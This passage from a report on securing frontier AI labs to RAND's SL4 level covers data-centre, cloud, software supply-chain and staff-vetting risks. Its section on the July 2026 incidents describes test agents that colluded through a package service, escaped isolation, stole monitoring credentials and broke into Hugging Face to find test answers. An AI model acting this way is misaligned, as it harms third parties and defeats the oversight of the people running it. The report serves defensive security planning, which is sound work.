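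The amount of traffic makes this hard to fix. If a site has 100,000 accelerators that each send 400 gigabits per second, they send 5 petabytes per second in total. One illicit copy of a 2-terabyte model would be 0.04 percent of a single second's traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at such speeds. Guo and Tomlinson likewise expect scale and complexity to make logging and anomaly detection very difficult.

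A lab that can't inspect everything inside its network can still closely inspect the few narrow connections to the outside that the SL4 benchmark relies on, which limits the damage to SL4. But an attacker who has already got in could gather the weights on one machine unnoticed, then wait for a technician to remove a drive.

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in a large cluster breaks down every day and sometimes every hour, so technicians visit often. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators need hands-on repair in a year, technicians handle about 14 a day, in addition to faulty drives, cables and power supplies. An SL4 site has to log every visit and account for every part that leaves. Destroying faulty drives on site could reduce the risk, but the site would have to give up warranty returns.

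Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server's main board that lets staff restart and update the server remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change the code that runs before the operating system starts. Malicious code at that level can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the hard drive. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who takes over these management systems could spread through a whole cluster. It recommends treating them as the most sensitive part of the network and isolating them. Operators can do this at a running site because the management network is relatively small and the change does not require new accelerators.

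The lab may find it harder to check the code inside the equipment. SL4 requires an audit of the source code of all hardware in use, but only a few companies make the key components. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this gives buyers less bargaining power. A vendor that can sell every chip it makes has little reason to let one customer audit its code.

### The cost of lost computing time

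Some retrofits require operators to switch off part of a data centre. The direct cost is:

cost = annual cost of the site × share offline × months offline / 12

If a one-gigawatt site costs $12 billion a year, including the chips, building and electricity, taking a tenth of it offline for a month would cost $100 million. That figure would be $67 million at an annual cost of $8 billion, and $125 million at $15 billion. These annual costs are assumptions, and the estimates exclude the retrofit construction itself.

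Retrofitting the site one-tenth at a time would take ten months and cost $1 billion in lost capacity. The site would have 90 percent of its computing power during that period, so a training run that normally used all of it would take about 11 percent longer. A lab that believes it is a few months ahead of its competitors might care more about the delay than the money.

The operator can save much of this cost by waiting to retrofit until it replaces the chips, when the machines in that part of the site are off and staff have to reconnect the cables anyway. But the weights remain less secure until then, and a lab that has just filled a site with new accelerators may not want to replace them for several years.

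The Foundation for American Innovation points out that lost computing time also complicates the choice of how to contain an intruder. At $12 billion a year, stopping the whole site costs about $1.4 million an hour. If security staff only suspect an intruder, a manager may press them to keep the site running while they investigate. A cluster with separate sections would let them stop only the affected part, which is another reason to plan for security in the original layout.

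### Renting from cloud companies

A lab that rents its data centre has to persuade the owner to make changes it could decide on itself if it owned the building, such as hiring guards or moving a wall. The owner may have thousands of other customers in the same buildings. In November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to partner with all three leading cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It therefore has to agree on security with three companies, all of which also develop their own AI models.

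Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the data centre operator wants to protect its equipment from malicious code. Each wants to inspect what the others are doing but has reasons not to let them inspect its own systems.

RAND's benchmark restricts cloud use at SL3, and the same restrictions apply at SL4. The lab must use a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate service for government work. Machines that hold weights cannot also serve other organisations. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material needs security comparable to the lab's own.

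Cloud companies already have some technical protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System, designed to stop Amazon's own operators from accessing customers' data. Amazon guarantees this in its service terms, and a third party has verified it. But a cloud operator may still control the administrative tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting access to these tools too, but acknowledge that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to check.

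A cloud contract can give the lab the right to inspect the site, see entry logs and approve the staff who work there. These rights help most when the provider is honest but some of its employees are careless or dishonest. A contract cannot physically stop an intelligence service that has recruited one of those employees, and compensation after the theft would not get the weights back.

### The dispute over cloud insiders

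*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), a forum post, argued that Anthropic's use of clouds was incompatible with its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy's ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to protect weights from corporate espionage teams. Habryka inferred from the regions where Claude was available that its weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The post argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights.

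Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk to try within the next year. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he complained that the company had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later message that a May 2025 policy update answered the objection. That update had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

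A second Anthropic employee argued that "insiders" naturally covers anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took the term to mean Anthropic's own staff. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and thought the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The employee disagreed, saying insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside it.

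Later in the exchange, the employee clarified that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that ASL-3 was still supposed to stop cloud staff who had access only to the machines. The employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against such staff, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. The employee's reading of the exclusion is narrower than the policy's written definition, which Anthropic kept in its February 2026 report.

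The limits of current chips support Habryka's technical point. NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing withstands a physical attack, so the technology cannot by itself stop someone who has unlimited time with a server. But few people at a cloud company have that much access. A technician acting alone would have to get past locks, cameras and colleagues, and might not know which of many thousands of machines held the weights. Habryka's scenario requires an executive to remove those obstacles.

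The definition of an insider matters much less for SL4, because a state may bribe, threaten or plant a cloud technician, and an SL4 system has to stop most such operations whether the technician works for the lab or its cloud provider. Anthropic would therefore need to bring its partners' buildings and staff up to the same level as its own, or make physical access to the machines useless to a thief. The second option would avoid many of the contract difficulties, but it depends on accelerators that can resist physical attack.

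### Why some work has to start years ahead

A chip's security features have to be in its design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop and a lab cannot influence a chip after its design is settled. They advise labs to specify what they need while vendors are still planning the architecture, put the requirements in purchase contracts, and test a sample of the chips before accepting delivery. A lab that waits for a crisis will have to use whatever accelerators are already on the market.

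Their task force has organised its SL5 draft around this problem. The first version covers only measures with long lead times, such as construction, hardware purchases and the development of specialist teams. It is meant to let labs activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the target as three to six months. The draft thanks contributors including Clinton and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

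Under this approach, a lab would build the parts that take a long time in advance, but wait to enforce the most disruptive rules. For example, it could build a data centre with separate rooms, spare cable routes and space for shielded racks, but keep its normal network connections until it needed to cut them. The lab would keep most of its productivity until then.

Building in advance makes financial sense if the extra cost is lower than the expected cost of a later retrofit. Suppose the extra features add $50 million to the cost of a new site, while adding them later would cost $300 million, including lost computing time. Ignoring interest, building them in advance saves the lab money on average if the chance that it will need them is more than one in six. The case for acting early is even stronger for chips, because nobody can add a missing circuit to a finished accelerator.

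Many of the long-lead requirements would also help a lab reach SL4:

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Use at SL4 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators with secure keys, attestation and isolated memory | Needed for confidential computing |
| Protection of accelerators against tampering | Needed, because the enclave has to resist physical attack |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | Needed, though SL4 lets the weights stay online |
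| Removal of wireless devices, cameras and microphones | Largely the same requirement |
| Racks with 100 decibels of shielding | Goes beyond SL4 |
| No connection between the network and the outside | Goes beyond SL4 |
| Alarmed conduits, even for encrypted cables between buildings | Goes beyond SL4 |

SL4 therefore does not require complete isolation or full shielding, the two most expensive items for research and construction. A lab that aims only for SL4 can start with the accelerators and the layout of its buildings. It would then also have much of what it needed if it later decided to pursue SL5.

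Six months may not be enough. The draft lists several open questions, including whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether a company can meaningfully certify its own facilities. Even with the building ready, staff would have to move their work onto an isolated network, which could reveal unforeseen problems.

Labs also must not neglect simpler work. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says a lab that has to pass through several levels within a few years should start the slowest higher-level measures while it finishes the lower levels. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be in this position, since Rosen judged that neither fully meets SL3.

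Standards are emerging for SL3 and SL5. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". The SL5 team presented its own standard and AI705, which adapts the ICD 705 building rules for AI data centres. No talk had SL4 in its title. An SL3 standard would still be useful to a lab aiming for SL4, because the SL4 benchmark includes every SL3 measure. It could also give labs clearer terms for cloud contracts and auditors specific requirements to check.

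## Securing fast-changing software and AI agents

A lab can change its software much faster than its chips or buildings, but every change may give attackers a new way in. At SL4, RAND wants the attack surface to be small enough for people to check, often by hand. A frontier lab's codebase is far too large for this. It also changes every day, and AI agents now write most of it.

### Why a lab's software is hard to shrink

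SL4 relies on manual review because OC4 attackers use flaws that nobody has reported, while automated scanners mostly detect flaws of known kinds. Even heavily examined programs contain such flaws. RAND cites OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Its users and developers reported 21 high-severity vulnerabilities over nine years.

A research codebase may rely on thousands of open-source packages, because each package a researcher installs tends to bring in others. Most of these packages get much less scrutiny than OpenSSL.

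Labs also accumulate old software that is hard to remove. A service that a small team set up for convenience may now support hundreds of projects, and the lab must find out what depends on it before removing it safely. Anthropic's company-wide hardening effort in the spring included retiring shared services and old configurations. Old code had already caused problems in training. When Anthropic investigated why some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, it found several misconfigurations and further problems from "messy code accumulating over time".

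Research tools also make security harder because they are built for speed. A researcher can use them to install a package, change a setting and run new code alongside a model within minutes, and so can an intruder with the researcher's login.

Fixing security gaps once is not enough either. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. They also appear when someone changes a system without realising that security depends on it.

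### Allowing only approved programs

Application allowlisting lets a machine run only programs on an approved list. At SL4, a program normally gets on the list only after a thorough review finds no significant vulnerabilities. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. A lab would need to put a great deal of effort into securing such a platform, or build its own.

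The workload depends mainly on the number of packages. Suppose the first review of a package takes two days, each package has one update a month, and each update takes two hours to review:

| Packages | First review of all packages | Staff needed to review updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 person-years | 1.3 people |
| 1,000 | 9 person-years | 13 people |
| 3,000 | 27 person-years | 40 people |

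With 3,000 packages, updates alone would occupy 40 members of a 100-person security team. These inputs are illustrative, and two days is probably too little for a large package.

Allowlisting also works less well for research code than for office software. Much research code consists of Python scripts, which a program called an interpreter runs. If the lab approves the interpreter and lets it run any script, the allowlist blocks very little, but if the lab has to approve every script, researchers need a new approval each time they change a line.

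The most practical compromise is to apply the strict list only to machines that can access the weights, so that it doesn't affect research on small models. This fits RAND's SL3 rule that code with access to weights should offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible.

Updates still create a conflict between speed and thoroughness for an SL4 lab, which has to review critical security updates in time to meet SL3's installation deadlines of seven days for production systems and two days for personal devices. RAND also permits unreviewed programs where there is an important business need. A lab could use this exception to keep its existing machine-learning platform, but an attacker could still exploit flaws that a review would have found.

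### Recording how software was built

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for proving where a program came from. At Level 3, a dedicated build service turns source code into a finished program and signs a record of the code and steps it used. The service isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key away from developers. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop therefore cannot forge a record, and servers can reject any program without a valid one.

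This means that nobody on a research team can compile a program on a laptop and copy it to the cluster. Once the lab has set up the build service, the extra delay for its own code can be small because the process is automatic. Outside packages take more work because many publishers provide no such record, so the lab would have to rebuild their packages from source. It cannot rebuild closed software, such as some of the code supplied with accelerators, so it has to trust the vendor.

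Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes SLSA as part of the company's own approach, which suggests that a large AI developer can use it. The paper also treats datasets and models as parts of the supply chain, so a lab may need to trace their origins as well as those of its programs.

Two attacks that RAND cites show that build records help against tampering during a build but not against a malicious maintainer. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into a network-management product while the vendor was building it. Level 3 makes this kind of tampering much harder. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library. The attacker had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project and could have published the same malicious code with flawless build records.

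RAND described SLSA in 2024 as useful but far from a guarantee. A program can meet the standard even if its dependencies do not, so the lab has to check the whole chain of packages separately.

### What four independent layers achieve

RAND requires four independent security layers partly because labs use software that nobody can fully check. If each layer fails against one attack in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together against one attack in 10,000 (0.1⁴).

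Now suppose that administrators control all four layers through one login system, which attackers breach 2 percent of the time. Whoever controls the login system can switch off every layer. If *s* is the chance of breaching the shared system, *p* is the chance that a layer fails by itself and *n* is the number of layers, then:

total risk = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *pⁿ*

| Layers | Total risk if fully independent | Total risk with the shared login |
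|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.00% |

With the shared login, four layers are about 200 times less secure than they appear, and adding four more makes almost no difference. Separating just one of the four from the login system would cut the risk to about 0.2 percent, because an attacker who breached the login would still have to defeat that layer.

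Single sign-on, which gives users one login for many systems, reduces the number of login systems an attacker can target. RAND recommends it at SL1, and an SL4 lab can keep it for ordinary work. But none of the four independent layers can rely on a login that also controls another layer. A cable with limited bandwidth meets this condition easily because it has no login.

Layers can share other weaknesses, such as reliance on the same operating system, cloud administrator's account or password store. Testing each layer alone may not reveal them. A lab could show with 95 percent confidence that one layer fails at most 10 percent of the time if the layer stopped all 29 of 29 independent attacks (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). To show directly, at the same confidence, that the combined layers fail at most once in 10,000 attacks, they would have to stop about 30,000 attacks in a row. The lab therefore has to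 show that the layers are independent mainly by tracing what each one depends on.

### AI agents as possible insiders

An AI agent that writes code needs many of the same permissions as an engineer. It may hold credentials, read internal documents, install packages and start jobs on a cluster. If it misuses this access, the lab faces an insider threat, even if no person intended harm.

The amount of code also makes human review difficult. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of a company securities filing, and daily output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A reviewer who could keep up with 45 engineers in 2024 could now keep up with only one. RAND's 24-hour wait gives people time to notice a bad change, but they may have too much code to read in that time.

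RAND's access limits apply only to the number of people, so if each of the 50 people who may work directly with weights ran 20 agents, 1,000 agents could have that access while the lab stayed within the limit. Background checks and the threat of prosecution would not restrain those agents. An outsider may also be able to take over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, without the risk of approaching an employee.

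Two agents built on the same model are a poor substitute for the two people who must approve a change to sensitive code, because the agents are likely to have similar faults. If one agent writes a change and the other reviews it, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes the writer missed.

In other ways, agents are easier to control than employees. A lab can record everything an agent does, confine it to an isolated environment, withdraw its access instantly and test thousands of copies before using it. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in one cybersecurity test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

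That is a large reduction, but labs run a huge number of agents. If one task in 10,000 led to a serious attempt to break the rules, a 100-fold reduction would make it one in a million. At ten million tasks a month, a lab would still have to stop about ten attempts every month.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

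*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack by AI agents that lasted several days. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Monitoring is not independent if an intruder can collect its credentials from the systems it monitors.

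OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
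| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and began repairing it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents found another route to the internet | The activity continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the activity to its tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity inside OpenAI and then to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI began stopping the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

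The package service was a security measure that let agents install software without connecting directly to the internet. But many research workloads shared one set of login details for it, so one weakness affected all of them. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found a new one within days.

Faulty tests contributed too. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar rule-breaking during training.

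OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe of its kind that the company has identified. Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached real systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. The company said its internal security had not contributed, but acknowledged that its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Meta disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing too. METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

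OpenAI responded by blocking outgoing connections from its research workloads, at least initially, and removing the package service from that environment. It also shut down the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is also creating more isolated test environments, further restricting access to weights and using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, OpenAI accepted that tighter controls would slow its research.

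Anthropic built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated environments. Before each evaluation, outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed and let the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

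These incidents show that agents can find a gap in a complicated research network faster than staff understand what is happening. They do not show that ordinary coding agents often attack their employers, because the tests encouraged hacking and ran without the usual safeguards. No theft of weights is known to have resulted. The changes also bring the labs closer to SL4, which likewise requires isolation and few outside connections. But the researchers who studied the OpenAI incident warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

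### Why the target keeps moving

SL4 becomes harder to reach as OC4 attackers improve, and AI gives weaker attackers abilities that once required a state's resources. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human direction. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

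Suppose a zero-day that once cost $500,000 to find now costs $25,000. An OC3 group with $1 million could afford 40 instead of two. The two independent layers RAND requires at SL3 might no longer be enough to stop criminals. In a system with four independent layers, if better tools raise each layer's chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent, the chance that all four fail rises from 0.01 to 0.81 percent.

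Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it.

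None of these attackers used Anthropic's Mythos models, so people with access to stronger models could probably do more. But many of the attacks relied on stolen passwords, deception and known flaws. This is weaker evidence that criminals now have many zero-days than it is that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper. Anthropic considers speed and scale across the whole attack a greater risk than the mass discovery of flaws.

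A 24-hour wait before code changes still blocks an attacker who needs to alter the interface to the weights, but not one who can reach the weights in three hours without changing the code. Security software therefore has to stop some actions automatically, even though this will sometimes interrupt legitimate research.

### Changing the encryption

AI has also weakened some of the mathematics on which computer security depends. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found no immediate threat to the public and have not named the affected algorithms. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, advised organisations to assume that anything using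 RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

Public-key cryptography, which often relies on RSA or elliptic curves, lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network and sign data to prove where it came from. A lab may use it for staff logins, encrypted connections, software updates and build records. An attacker who could forge these signatures might make a malicious program look approved. If several security layers relied on the same algorithm and it was broken, they could all fail together, as they could if they shared a login.

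The replacements are post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the newly discovered flaws do not affect those published by the US agency NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

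To make the change, a lab has to find every program and device that uses the old algorithms, including forgotten internal services and vendors' equipment. Hardware may take the longest to change. RAND suggests that an SL4 interface could use reprogrammable chips or, if its design is very stable, chips with fixed functions. A lab can load a new algorithm onto a reprogrammable chip but has to replace a fixed-function one. Changing the algorithm also doesn't protect data that an attacker has already copied, so someone who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights could still read them after breaking the old encryption.

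A lab should also prepare to change algorithms again. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk, but the result suggests that AI can find weaknesses in newer cryptographic schemes.

The move will compete with other SL4 work for engineers in the first half of 2027. Some of the work overlaps, because both require a complete inventory of the lab's software and connections.

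### How far AI can help defenders

In an August 2026 letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A lab can search its own source code for flaws before release, using models that outsiders cannot yet access, which gives it an advantage over most attackers. OpenAI used its own models to look for flaws in its critical infrastructure after the July incident.

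AI has greatly reduced the time and labor needed to rewrite old software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. Because rewriting software now takes less work, RAND's suggestion that a lab build its own machine-learning platform is much more realistic than it was in 2024. A lab could also replace large packages with small programs that contain only the functions it needs.

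Checking the result by hand would take much longer than writing it. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to read 535,000 lines. AI therefore helps most with SL4 if the lab uses it to shrink the security-critical code rather than mainly to add features, which would give people more code to review.

Formal verification can replace some of that review. It proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the security company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, it first fixed bugs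 it had found.

These proofs cover limited properties. For example, some show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. A program without memory errors can still give the wrong person access to the weights. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof also depends on how the theorem is stated, and checking that statement often takes a human expert. Verification is most useful for small components with simple rules, such as an SL4 interface that accepts a request and returns only text.

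Getting patches sooner helps only if the lab installs them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents took over one machine through a flaw that was already public. If attackers can exploit a newly announced flaw within a day, a lab that takes the full seven days SL3 allows to install the patch is exposed for six days. AI can test an urgent update in hours, but the lab still has to decide how much human review to skip.

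AI reviewers also need to be independent of the agents whose work they check. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws independently, only 1 percent get past both. If they share a blind spot covering 5 percent of flaws, at least 5 percent get through, even if the lab adds more copies of the same reviewer. The lab could reduce this risk by combining different models with proof checkers and human reviewers, and by keeping hardware limits that still hold when all these checks miss a flaw.

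## Staff vetting, expertise and the authority of security teams

A state that cannot breach a lab's software can still recruit an employee or get its own agent hired. SL4 therefore includes measures for staff, investors and management. These measures would make a frontier lab resemble a defence contractor, whereas most labs grew out of research groups that shared their work freely.

### What the benchmark asks of a company

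RAND bases its two tiers of insider controls on existing US government programmes. The lower tier follows the National Insider Threat Policy of 2012. Agencies covered by the policy monitor activity on classified networks, train staff to recognise warning signs, and let a small team combine computer logs with personnel files. At a lab, such a team might notice that an engineer who had just been denied a promotion was downloading files at night.

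The upper tier of vetting is modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear weapons, whose officials review each person's security record, work history and medical file, and suspend anyone whose reliability is in doubt. A lab can copy the suspensions more easily than the medical reviews, because the Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers ask staff medical questions only when the job requires it.

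The other organisational measures also conflict with the habits of an open research company:

| SL4 measure | What it asks of the lab | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity testing | Occasionally test whether employees behave honestly | Staff may feel that managers are trying to trap them |
| Reporting illegitimate access | Tell staff whom to contact, including the FBI if a senior official is involved | People have to report colleagues and bosses |
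| Secrecy about defences | Restrict documents on how the lab protects weights, and discuss them only in secure places | Engineers are used to searching each other's documents |
| Outside testers | Hire a team with a proven record against foreign intelligence services | Few such people exist, and many cannot describe their past work |
| Leak prevention above other goals | Give security a meaningful share of the budget and a veto over network, product and workplace decisions | Launches and research may have to wait |

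RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but notes that some forms of testing deter it. The evidence for reporting worrying behaviour is better. In a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases that ended in a conviction for stealing data. The study does not show how often the same behaviour would cast suspicion on innocent people.

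### Known insider cases

The clearest proven case of insider theft at an AI company is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's chips and AI data centres to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. To get around Google's monitoring, he copied text into a notes app and converted it to PDF files. He began the uploads about three years after Google hired him, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

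One case, at OpenAI, has been alleged but not proven. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone put it there. Cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

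Prosecutors say the engineer had communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, and agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

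Other cases involve less evidence of espionage, or none. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic扩大反内鬼招聘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. That dispute is commercial and does not involve a foreign state.

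*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive lost his post in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not believe that company secrets were compromised, and China has denied any espionage.

None of these cases is a known theft of weights. Ding took documents, and a recorder in a conference room could capture plans and research ideas but not terabytes of weights. Both engineers had been employed for more than a year before the acts, which suggests that watching for changes in employees during their employment matters at least as much as vetting them at hiring. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also called for tighter controls on what employees can access.

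### What a private employer may check

Labs can vet staff without government help, but US and Californian law limits what they may ask and when. At a lab in San Francisco, the process would look roughly like this:

1. Before making an offer, the lab can verify degrees and past jobs, call references and read public social media posts. It may not ask about criminal convictions yet, and California bars it from demanding social media passwords.
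2. After a conditional offer, it can check criminal records. California allows credit checks only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. If an outside company does the screening, the candidate must consent in writing and receive a copy of the report before the lab rejects them because of it.
3. During employment, the lab can monitor its own devices and networks and repeat the checks. RAND's benchmark includes extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems.
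4. If something goes missing, the lab can interview staff and examine its records.

Huxiu reports that security officers have recommended checks on social contacts and finances, and even polygraph tests. But the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring polygraph tests, with a narrow exception for investigations of specific losses.

Even where polygraphs are legal, they produce many false alarms. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Any screening method has this problem when spies are rare, so a lab would have to investigate each flag before acting on it.

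False identities are another problem, because a record check covers only the person the applicant claims to be. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). North Korea has used this method widely. In 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at over 300 companies. A lab can make such fraud much harder by meeting new staff in person and checking their documents.

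It is much harder to detect a qualified engineer who uses a real name and has a clean record but secretly works for a foreign government. A private employer cannot search intelligence files and may get little useful information from the country that sent the applicant.

The vetting workload depends on how many people the lab screens closely. RAND's limits on direct, output-limited and copying access to weights add up to at most 170 people. If each person were screened every six months and each screening took ten hours, two full-time investigators could screen the whole group. Screening 5,000 employees in the same way would take about 55 investigators, more than half of a 100-person security team. These inputs are illustrative, but the comparison shows why RAND separates people with access to weights from everyone else.

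### What a government clearance adds

SL4 does not require security clearances, because a company could run comparable controls itself. A clearance would still close part of the gap in private vetting, because government investigators can search intelligence and law enforcement records.

Applicants for a Top Secret clearance have to describe their foreign contacts, travel, finances and drug use, in some cases going back ten years or more. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Once someone has a clearance, automated checks continue for events such as an arrest or sudden debt.

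A government agency has to sponsor an employee's application for a security clearance, normally because the company has classified work. The company also needs a clearance of its own. In 2025, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took an average of about eight months. An engineer might be unable to start cleared work for that long, although some applicants get interim access sooner.

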